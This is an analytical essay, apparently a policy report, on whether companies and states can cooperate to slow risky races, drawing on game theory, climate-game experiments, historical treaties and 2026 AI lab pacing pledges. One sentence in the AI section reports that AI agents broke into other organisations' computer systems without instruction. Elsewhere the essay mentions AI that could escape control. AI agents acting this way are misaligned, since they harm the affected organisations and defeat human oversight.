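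One reason nearly everyone describes the contest as a race is that companies and governments are visibly hurrying. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can race without having a good reason to. She imagines several cities, each hauling a huge wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this is not enough reason for a city to join in. Whether there is good reason to race matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss negotiation as hopeless. Both arguments depend on the incentives being those of a race, which the hurry alone can't establish.

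The most serious difficulty for the case against the arms-race picture is that some participants may not believe in the danger. Carlsmith points out that such an actor is in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks superintelligence carries no risk of extinction will rush whatever its rival does, so it isn't in a stag hunt. It also thinks a joint slowdown would only delay the benefits, so it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither inspections nor a rival's promise of good behaviour will persuade it to slow down. One such government is enough to undermine cooperation among the rest, since their best response to a country that will certainly rush is usually to rush as well.

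Grace's answer would be to change what people believe. She notes that almost nobody eats sand, even though no treaty forbids it, because people know it would be bad for them. If advanced AI really is that dangerous to whoever builds it, spreading good information might achieve much of what an agreement would. This hope is reasonable when building it is close to suicide. But when the builder has a fair chance of surviving and winning, two governments could both be well informed and still not trust each other. Carlsmith adds that each side's expectation that the other will defect can then lead both to defect.

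### What people do when they play

The models show that people in a stag hunt can cooperate, but not how often they will. Economists and psychologists have studied this in laboratories, mostly with climate change in mind. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that many later experiments adapt. Six students start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

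If everyone pays €2 a round, the group just reaches the target and each player goes home with €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect €36 at the 10% risk, €20 at the 50% risk and only €4 at the 90% risk. At 10%, the players are better off gambling, so missing the target is not a failure of coordination. At 90%, the game is like a stag hunt with six hunters, because everyone prefers success and nobody gains by holding back money that the group needs. Half of the groups at 90% reached the target, and hardly any did at the lower risks. A clear common interest got some groups to cooperate, but others missed an outcome that all their members wanted.

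Players in that experiment started out equally rich and could not talk to each other. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues varied both conditions in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), using a version with a 50% risk and 40 groups of six students. A computer set the players' payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, every player paid €2 a round. In the unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and the other three paid nothing, so those three entered the fourth round €12 richer than the rest. In half of the groups, players could twice announce how much they intended to pay, but the announcements were not binding.

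| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

With only ten groups in each cell, these differences could partly be luck. Even the largest effect of pledging, an increase from two successes to six, is statistically weak. The players' behaviour within the groups is more informative. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich players paid €3.17 on average in the first round they controlled, against €2.06 in the groups that failed, and by the end they had almost made up the difference. An early payment by a rich player is good evidence of willingness because it costs money. The players also disagreed predictably about what was fair. After the game, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich ones agreed that the rich should pay more.

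All these players knew exactly how much they had to raise. We rarely know exactly where real dangers begin, and Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what difference this makes. They put 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The players made non-binding proposals and pledges, then chose once how many chips to buy.

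When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten groups that had the same threshold but could lose anything from €10 to €20 also avoided it. Cooperation collapsed in the 20 groups whose threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Sixteen were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it. The 20 groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average, although they had proposed targets of more than 160.

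The collapse happens because uncertainty about the threshold turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. When the threshold is 150 and everyone else has bought 15 chips, your own 15 determine whether you lose €15. They cost you €6, so you buy them. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to you. Adding the €0.05 that every chip pays you, the chip is worth €0.20. An expensive chip costs €1, so you don't buy it, although it is worth €2 to the ten players together. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect as long as the average loss stays the same, because each player's contribution still determines the outcome.

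Uncertainty about the threshold also changed how players used pledges, because non-binding pledges help people who want to coordinate but do little when people want to free ride. With a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and both failures happened because one person bought far fewer. With an uncertain threshold, about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged, and players used their pledges mainly to get each other to contribute money.

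In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) asked how much uncertainty it takes to undermine cooperation. By the reasoning above, an expensive chip is worth buying only if €15 divided by the width of the range exceeds the chip's net cost of €0.95, so the range must be narrower than about 15.8 chips. They tested narrower and wider ranges with 50 groups of ten students.

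| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

The six groups that fell short in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping catastrophe. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 left groups with almost no chance, as the theory predicts. The top and bottom rows match the earlier experiment so exactly that they probably come from the same groups, and they shouldn't count as a replication.

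The theory is less accurate about how much players contribute. It predicts that players beyond the dividing line buy nothing, but most of them bought something, typically the ten cheap chips. People often give more than narrow self-interest would suggest, but here the extra contributions were not enough to prevent the disaster.

If uncertainty is the obstacle, better science might remove it in time. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this in a game with 240 people in groups of six. They played for ten rounds and stood to lose 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, without advance notice, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it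 was between $108 and $132.

Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss on average, compared with 42% for groups that stayed uncertain. The chance was 38% after the vague warning and 61% after the precise one. Ten groups per condition are too few to confirm that the precise warning improved the odds, but groups that received it did pay significantly more than groups that received no warning. Payments of $22 each would have made them completely safe. Most groups instead aimed for about $20 each, the middle of the range, and so accepted roughly a 50% chance of the loss to save $2 per person. Only two of the ten groups paid enough to be sure of avoiding it.

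The 42% success rate is also far higher than that of Barrett and Dannenberg's most uncertain groups, which were nearly certain to fail. This may be partly because players who choose ten times can see what the others are doing and respond, although the two games also differ in other ways.

Perhaps people need to feel some damage before they act. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti (2026) put 540 students into 90 groups of six. Each student had £40, and each group had to reach a target of £120 or face a 90% chance of losing everything. A third of the groups played this basic game. The others also faced a smaller loss after rounds two, four, six and eight if they had fallen behind schedule. The loss was always £1 a head for some of these groups and rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16 for the rest.

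Payments rose just before these deadlines and fell again afterwards. Only 9 of 30 groups with the constant loss and 12 of 30 with the growing one met all four interim targets, although meeting them cost nothing extra. Groups that faced interim losses reached the final target about as often as groups that played the basic game.

Milinski and Innocenti blame group failures on players they call extortioners, who paid less than their fair share of £20 and left the others to cover the gap or lose everything. About 35% of players did this. More than half of the rest paid over £20, which was sensible because a fair player who refused to subsidise a free rider would probably have lost everything. Groups failed when they had too many free riders for the others to make up the shortfall.

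This explanation is plausible, but two parts of it deserve caution. Milinski and Innocenti sorted the players by how much they had paid in total, so groups with many low payers were bound to miss the target more often, whatever the players' motives were. And the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes such people as a fixed type who "cannot be disciplined", which goes further than the experiment, where losses fell on generous and selfish players alike and nobody could talk to a free rider or punish one. The experiment does suggest that damage shared by everyone is a poor substitute for a penalty on the person who caused it. Talking might not have changed the free riders either. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, another experiment with this kind of game, communication did not sway the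 free riders, but it helped the cooperative players persevere when the group fell behind.

### From students to governments

Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 sources on games of this kind. In 92 of the studies all the players were students, and only 21 studies drew on groups such as policymakers or people whose work climate change affects. In nearly all the games the players start with no shared history, whereas governments come to a negotiation with decades of promises and grievances. Cooperating in the games usually means paying into a shared fund, but in real life it often means giving up something profitable. Many of the games end in a single disaster that either happens or doesn't, while much of the harm from climate change builds up gradually.

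So the success rates themselves are very weak evidence about governments, and they don't show that states have an 80% chance of avoiding a danger whose threshold they know. The comparisons between conditions are more useful, because the experimenters changed one thing and held the rest constant. They give some reason to think that uncertainty about where a danger begins harms cooperation more than uncertainty about how bad it is. The link between early payments by rich players and success is weaker evidence, because the players chose those payments themselves, and the more generous groups might have succeeded anyway. Even the comparisons between conditions may not apply to states. The best reason to think they do is that most of them fit a theory that applies to any self-interested player, whether a student or a state.

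That theory also suggests where the findings might not apply. The dividing line in Barrett and Dannenberg's game depends on the size of the loss compared with the cost of avoiding it. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the line would move from about 16 chips to about 158, and cooperation could survive even when the threshold lay anywhere between 100 and 200. An existential catastrophe is an enormous loss, so states might cooperate against one despite deep uncertainty. But they would have to weigh the loss at close to its full size, and people are bad at that. The uncertainty may also be much wider, since nobody knows within even a factor of ten how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that could escape control.

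Governments have tools that the students lacked. They can talk for years, send inspectors and make trade depend on good behaviour. But they also answer to voters. In a similar game, described in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected people to decide for them and chose those who used extortion to make others cooperate. If voters reward leaders who contribute little and make other countries contribute more, governments may behave worse than the individuals they represent.

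The experiments are probably a better guide to emissions than to a race to superintelligence. A student who paid nothing saved a few euros and gained no power over the others. Generous players could also make up for a selfish one, just as some countries can cut their emissions further when others won't. But if one country alone can build a system that escapes control, extra restraint by the others can't make up for it. The students also had to play in their assigned group, while a state can decline to join a treaty or leave it later.

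## Why some agreements between states have held and others have not

With no world government to enforce it, a treaty lasts only as long as its members would rather be in it than out of it. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett modelled such agreements and found that they could achieve little more than countries would on their own.

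### Why the coalition stops at three

Take ten identical countries that share one atmosphere. Each unit of pollution that any of them cuts is worth 1 to every country. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the ten countries together cut *Q* units, a country that cuts *q* of them gets

*Q* − *q*²/2.

A country acting alone stops cutting when the next unit would cost it more than the 1 it gains. Each country therefore cuts 1 unit, and the ten together cut 10. If all ten cooperate, they count the benefit to everyone, so each cuts 10 units. The total rises to 100, and each country's payoff rises from 9.5 to 50.

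Now suppose only *k* countries form a coalition. Each member cuts *k* units, because it counts the benefit to all *k* members, and each outsider still cuts 1. A member that leaves saves (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs but loses 2*k* − 2 in benefits, because it and the remaining members all cut less.

| Members before one leaves | Leaver saves | Leaver loses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
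| 10 | 49.5 | 18 |

A member of a three-member coalition neither gains nor loses by leaving, but a member of any larger coalition gains, so no stable coalition has more than three members. The three members cut 3 units each and the seven outsiders cut 1 each, for a total of 16, compared with 10 under no agreement and 100 under full cooperation.

The coalition is limited to three countries no matter how many countries there are or what a unit of abatement is worth or costs. With 100 countries, total abatement would be 100 units with no agreement, 106 with the coalition and 10,000 with full cooperation. So the more countries share the problem, the less the treaty achieves relative to what is possible. Other assumptions about costs and benefits allow larger coalitions. But Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, points out that in two standard versions of the model,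 larger coalitions form only when full cooperation would be nearly identical to what countries do without a treaty.

Many real treaties have nearly 200 members. If the model is roughly right, either those treaties require little of most members, or something outside the model keeps the members in.

### What can hold a larger coalition together

Trade measures can keep countries in a treaty. Suppose members refuse to trade with non-members, and each lost trading partner reduces a country's payoff by 4 (a figure chosen for illustration). A country that leaves a treaty of all ten would still gain 31.5 on pollution, but it would lose 36 from losing nine trading partners, so it stays.

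Getting started is difficult because the second country to join would gain one trading partner and lose eight. With these numbers, the sixth country to join would be worse off, the seventh would break even and the eighth would gain. Trade measures have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which everyone joins if enough others do. Barrett thinks this is partly why the Montreal Protocol succeeded.

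A minimum-participation clause helps a treaty get started. The treaty binds no country until enough have ratified it, so a country can ratify early without having to cut pollution or lose trade almost alone.

Without trade measures, a clause requiring all ten countries to ratify the treaty may not stop one from refusing. Each country gets a payoff of 50 with the treaty and 9.5 without it, so all ten should ratify if they expect the clause to be enforced. But if one refuses, the other nine can get 41.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. A country that expects them to do this can refuse and get 81.5.

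Side payments have a similar weakness when countries are alike. A coalition of three could afford to pay a fourth country to join, since the newcomer would lose 1.5 by joining and the three members together would gain 7.5. But each of the original three would then do better by leaving. Payments work better when countries differ, for example when a rich country suffers most of the damage and a poor one can prevent it cheaply.

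Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can also threaten to stop cutting pollution if anyone cheats, but ending cooperation permanently would hurt the punishers too. Once a country has cheated, everyone would rather forgive it and start again, so a government that foresees this has little to fear. Barrett's 1994 paper includes a model of repeated dealings that allows only threats countries would still want to carry out after someone cheats, and there too treaties achieve little. Other economists have since designed shorter punishments that countries would gain by carrying out, and have found conditions under which these sustain full cooperation.

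Even when the threshold for a catastrophe is known, countries will keep a treaty to avoid it only if the catastrophe would be bad enough. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries can avoid a catastrophe if each does a share of the work, at a cost of 450 per country. The group benefits from doing this if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50. But a country gains by abandoning its share unless the catastrophe would cost it at least 420.5. If the cost is between those two figures, the countries know exactly what they have to do and would all benefit, but no treaty in the model gets them to do it.

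### Six agreements compared

Barrett built his model for pollution, but it suggests questions about any treaty. The table answers them for six agreements.

| Agreement | Who gained from defecting | Could others see cheating? | Cost of compliance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Any state that wanted its own bomb | Only with inspectors on the ground | Very high for the Soviet Union and the United States | Never adopted |
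| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | A few states with dangerous enemies | Usually, with some serious misses | Low for most states | Nine states now have nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Any state that wanted a secret weapon | Hardly | Low for states that saw little use for the weapons | The Soviet Union broke it for nearly two decades |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Producers and users of cheap chemicals | Yes, from air samples | Low once substitutes existed | Countries phased out nearly all the chemicals |
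| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Countries facing expensive cuts | Yes | High for some members, nothing for others | The United States stayed out and Canada left |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Countries facing expensive cuts | Yes | Whatever each country chose | Nearly universal, with pledges that fall short |

### Nuclear weapons

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented his country's plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, so the Soviets would have to open their country to inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first, which would have required the Americans to give up their monopoly in exchange for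 little more than a promise.

Stalin was already building a bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in 1949, and he would probably have wanted one even if he had trusted the Americans. The plan looks like a stag hunt that failed for lack of assurance, which a better sequence of steps might have provided, but its failure is therefore weak evidence about what careful design can achieve between governments that both want a deal.

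The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an easier task. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiated towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections, and in return they got access to civilian nuclear technology. Most of them had no strong wish for a bomb as long as their neighbours didn't get one, and some had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. The treaty deserves some of the credit, but nobody knows how much, because many members would have stayed non-nuclear without it.

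States that badly wanted nuclear weapons often got them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built their own weapons, while North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors also missed a secret Iraqi programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

The treaty is now under more strain. WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the 191 parties could not agree on a final document in May, the third failure in a row. The United States and Iran accused each other throughout the conference, three months after American and Israeli airstrikes began a war over Iran's nuclear programme. Iran has refused to let inspectors into sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*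 (2026) notes that a single regional issue caused each of the three deadlocks. Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) found in November that disputes continued over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, the three parts of the original bargain.

States remain bound by the treaty even when a conference fails. The war may matter more. Governments could conclude from it that they need nuclear weapons to avoid being attacked, or that coming close to building one invites an attack. It is too early to tell which lesson they have learned.

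### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so cheating is hard to detect even for someone inside the building.

The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted it had existed. Other governments took more than a decade to establish what had happened, even after a fatal leak in a large city.

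The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, when it had nuclear weapons and saw little need for biological ones. It therefore complied with a ban on weapons it no longer wanted, while the Soviet Union still wanted them and violated the ban. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of honest laboratories. Their concern about missing cheats was reasonable, since a biological weapons programme needs far less space and equipment than a missile base.

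### Ozone and climate

Barrett (1999) lists the ozone layer and the climate among the problems that, in their original form, have at least some features of a prisoner's dilemma. But the United States, the largest consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals, had good reason to cut them alone. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that doing so would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of almost $1.4 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer, even if no other country followed.

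Other countries had weaker reasons to act, so the design of the Montreal Protocol mattered. It restricted members' trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and in some products that contained them. Members could credibly threaten this because it would do them little harm, unlike a ban on all trade. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. Developing countries got extra time to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund helped pay for their switch to substitutes.

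Cheating was also visible. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

Greenhouse gas emissions are also fairly easy to observe, but cutting them is much more expensive. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries promised to bring their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, by 2008–2012. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by leaving or by refusing a target for that period. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. The United States had never ratified the protocol. Barrett blames Kyoto's failure mainly on the lack of enforcement, while the Hartwell Paper, a 2010 critique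 of climate policy, blames the whole approach.

Kyoto also shows that minimum-participation clauses can let one country delay a treaty. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by countries responsible for 55% of the rich world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia. Russia did not ratify until 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

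Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and reports on its progress, with no penalty for failure. This removed most of the reasons to stay out. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, but almost every other country has stayed. In its 2025 assessment, the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. The sharp fall in the price of solar power and batteries would have produced some of that improvement anyway.

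### After New START

Neither side can free-ride on an arms control treaty between two states, because each knows that the other's restraint depends on its own. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) describes how the treaty broke down. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. Both countries then stopped exchanging data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

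New START's limits lasted longer than its inspections. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that in January 2025 the US State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The department was also highly confident that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. So without inspectors in Russia, American intelligence could still rule out a major breach, but not a small one.

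New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Washington never accepted. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but there is little evidence of one. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How America's 'best' became the enemy of the good") described the two countries as having neither an informal arrangement nor negotiations.

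Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, told Kommersant that he knew of no American move beyond them. The limits may suit both sides even without a treaty, but six months is too short to tell, since governments plan and build nuclear forces over years. Kimball also saw many signs that the United States was preparing to expand its arsenal.

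The United States and Russia each want a replacement for New START to cover more than the original did. New START left out tactical nuclear weapons, and an American official quoted in Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* called Russia's lead in them an "intolerable disadvantage". The United States also wants China to join, and Russia wants Britain and France. China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000. A freeze would make China's inferiority permanent, and a common limit of 1,550 would let it more than double its arsenal, so it is hard to find a limit that suits both Beijing and Washington.

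Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration set no deadline or format for negotiations and did not commit them to a new treaty, according to Hilotin's *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026). Kimball thought the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

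### The Pandemic Agreement

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its hardest part to an annex, which is supposed to settle how countries share dangerous pathogens and who gets the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) reports that governments missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves up to another year. According to the WHO, they were still negotiating in November and reaffirmed their aim of finishing by May 2027. Countries can't ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, and 60 of them must ratify it before it takes effect. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, estimated in May that this could take two to three years.

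Several developing countries, many of them in Africa, want the Pandemic Agreement to guarantee that they will get the products developed from the pathogens they share. European countries with large pharmaceutical industries reply that compulsory sharing could discourage research. A vague promise is worth little because a country can't take back a genetic sequence once it has sent it, and the vaccines come months later, when rich governments are under pressure to serve their own citizens first. Swissinfo's *The world will have to wait another year for final Pandemic Agreement* (2026) reports that wealthy countries hoarded doses during Covid-19 while poorer ones waited. It is reasonable for poorer countries to hold out for firm terms now, even though the delay leaves everyone less prepared.

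### Keeping promises that cost little

States obey most of their treaties most of the time. Some scholars concluded that treaties rarely need penalties and that most violations come from confusion or lack of capacity. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that high compliance may show only that treaties require little. If a town sets its speed limit at 150 km/h, nearly every driver will obey it, and the police will have hardly any effect on how fast people drive.

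The "depth" of a treaty can be measured by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. States are more tempted to cheat on deeper treaties, so those treaties need stronger penalties. On this view, good behaviour under shallow treaties is very weak evidence of how states would behave under a deep one.

Every country that stayed bound by a Kyoto Protocol target through 2012 met it, counting purchased credits, yet global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Russia and much of Eastern Europe met their targets easily because their economies had collapsed in the 1990s. The countries that would have had to change most either stayed out or left. Similarly, the Paris Agreement has nearly universal membership because each government chooses how much to promise.

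But shallow treaties can become deeper. In 1987 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed only to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Three years later, with better science and cheaper substitutes, they agreed to phase them out. Rivals have also kept deep agreements for a time. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, with each side's inspectors watching the other. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile. Downs and his colleagues are right that compliance alone proves little, but that doesn't make every modest treaty worthless.

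### Technologies that nobody built

States have also shown restraint without treaties. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people undercount restraint because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. Few people remember the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, though the hydrogen bomb is well known. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust" even though an attempt to ban it by treaty failed. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

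When a government drops a project, later observers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked. They are sometimes right, and Maas accepts that many of these projects ended because of cost, doubts about feasibility or bureaucratic infighting. But he thinks that treaty commitments, public pressure or concern about risk mattered in a few cases.

His argument is a good reason to doubt that states always build whatever gives them an advantage. It is much weaker evidence that rivals can agree to hold back, because most of his examples are decisions one government made alone. Giving up a nuclear-powered aircraft is easy if it is expensive and heavy and the enemy's version would be no better. Some apparent restraint is also false. For years the Soviet Union appeared to have given up biological weapons while secretly continuing to develop them.

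Maas himself doubts that the pattern carries over easily to AI. Governments have found it easier to abandon technologies that took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, especially when a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. Many competing companies develop AI, and they earn money from each new model.

### Whether there is a base rate

The six agreements in the table can't give a reliable success rate for agreements between states. Only the Montreal Protocol came close to resolving its problem, which gives one in six, or 17%, but counting the NPT and Paris as successes too raises the rate to 50%. Even if the six were a random sample, one success in six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64% (95% confidence interval). They are far from a random sample, because people remember treaties that failed badly or succeeded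 unusually well.

A broader survey avoids some of this selection but does not supply a rate either. Rhodes and Kemp (2024) mapped international arrangements for eight kinds of hazard in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*. They found that international law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, though usually inadequately and often without clear means of enforcement, and barely addresses the catastrophic uses of AI. Cooperation on detecting asteroids works fairly well, as the theory would predict, since no country gains by hiding an asteroid from the others.

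The cases roughly suggest that agreements have done best where few members wanted to defect, others could see cheating, and compliance cost little. These advantages tend to occur together. Montreal had all of them, so we can't tell from its success which one mattered most, or whether good design could make up for a missing advantage. Kyoto and the Biological Weapons Convention are more informative because each had one advantage and still failed. Kyoto failed with Canada even though everyone could see its emissions, and the Biological Weapons Convention failed with the Soviet Union even though giving up germ weapons would have saved the country money.

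An estimate of a new agreement's chances should therefore start from the cases most like it, rather than an average over all treaties. For a ban on engineering deadlier pathogens, the closest case is the Biological Weapons Convention, because in both cases small laboratories could do the forbidden work in secret. The comparison is imperfect, since a state that engineers a pathogen able to spread worldwide also endangers its own people. That gives it a reason for restraint that the Soviet Union did not have with anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person.

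## Whether AI companies and rival governments can agree to slow down

No past treaty closely resembles an agreement to slow AI development. Governments owned the missiles they negotiated over, whereas private companies build the most capable AI systems. But since June 2026 the companies, and to a lesser extent the American and Chinese governments, have been making public offers, so there is now some direct evidence of what they will accept.

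### What the companies have promised

Anthropic acted first, on 4 June, when it said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes its conditions. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle in advance what starts a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. None of these arrangements existed, so the promise did not require Anthropic to slow down or pause at the time.

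Over the summer, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems without being told to. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

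Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's AI company was notably absent. The Next Web reported that Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". People could sign without agreeing on whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, which helps explain why so many signed. The statement is therefore stronger evidence that insiders are worried than that their employers would stop.

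In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly and proposing three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

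According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the idea, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would do little about the danger that most worried the July signatories, AI that speeds up the building of its own successors, because a company can use a model for that without releasing it.

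On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security work was not ready. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

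| Promise | Company | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or pause (June) | Anthropic | Yes, they must verifiably do the same |
| Admit outside evaluators (September) | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No |
| Limit the rate of progress jointly (September) | Proposed by Anthropic | Yes, and on government support |
| Delay one large training run by at least six weeks (November) | Anthropic | No |
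| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable (November) | Anthropic | No |

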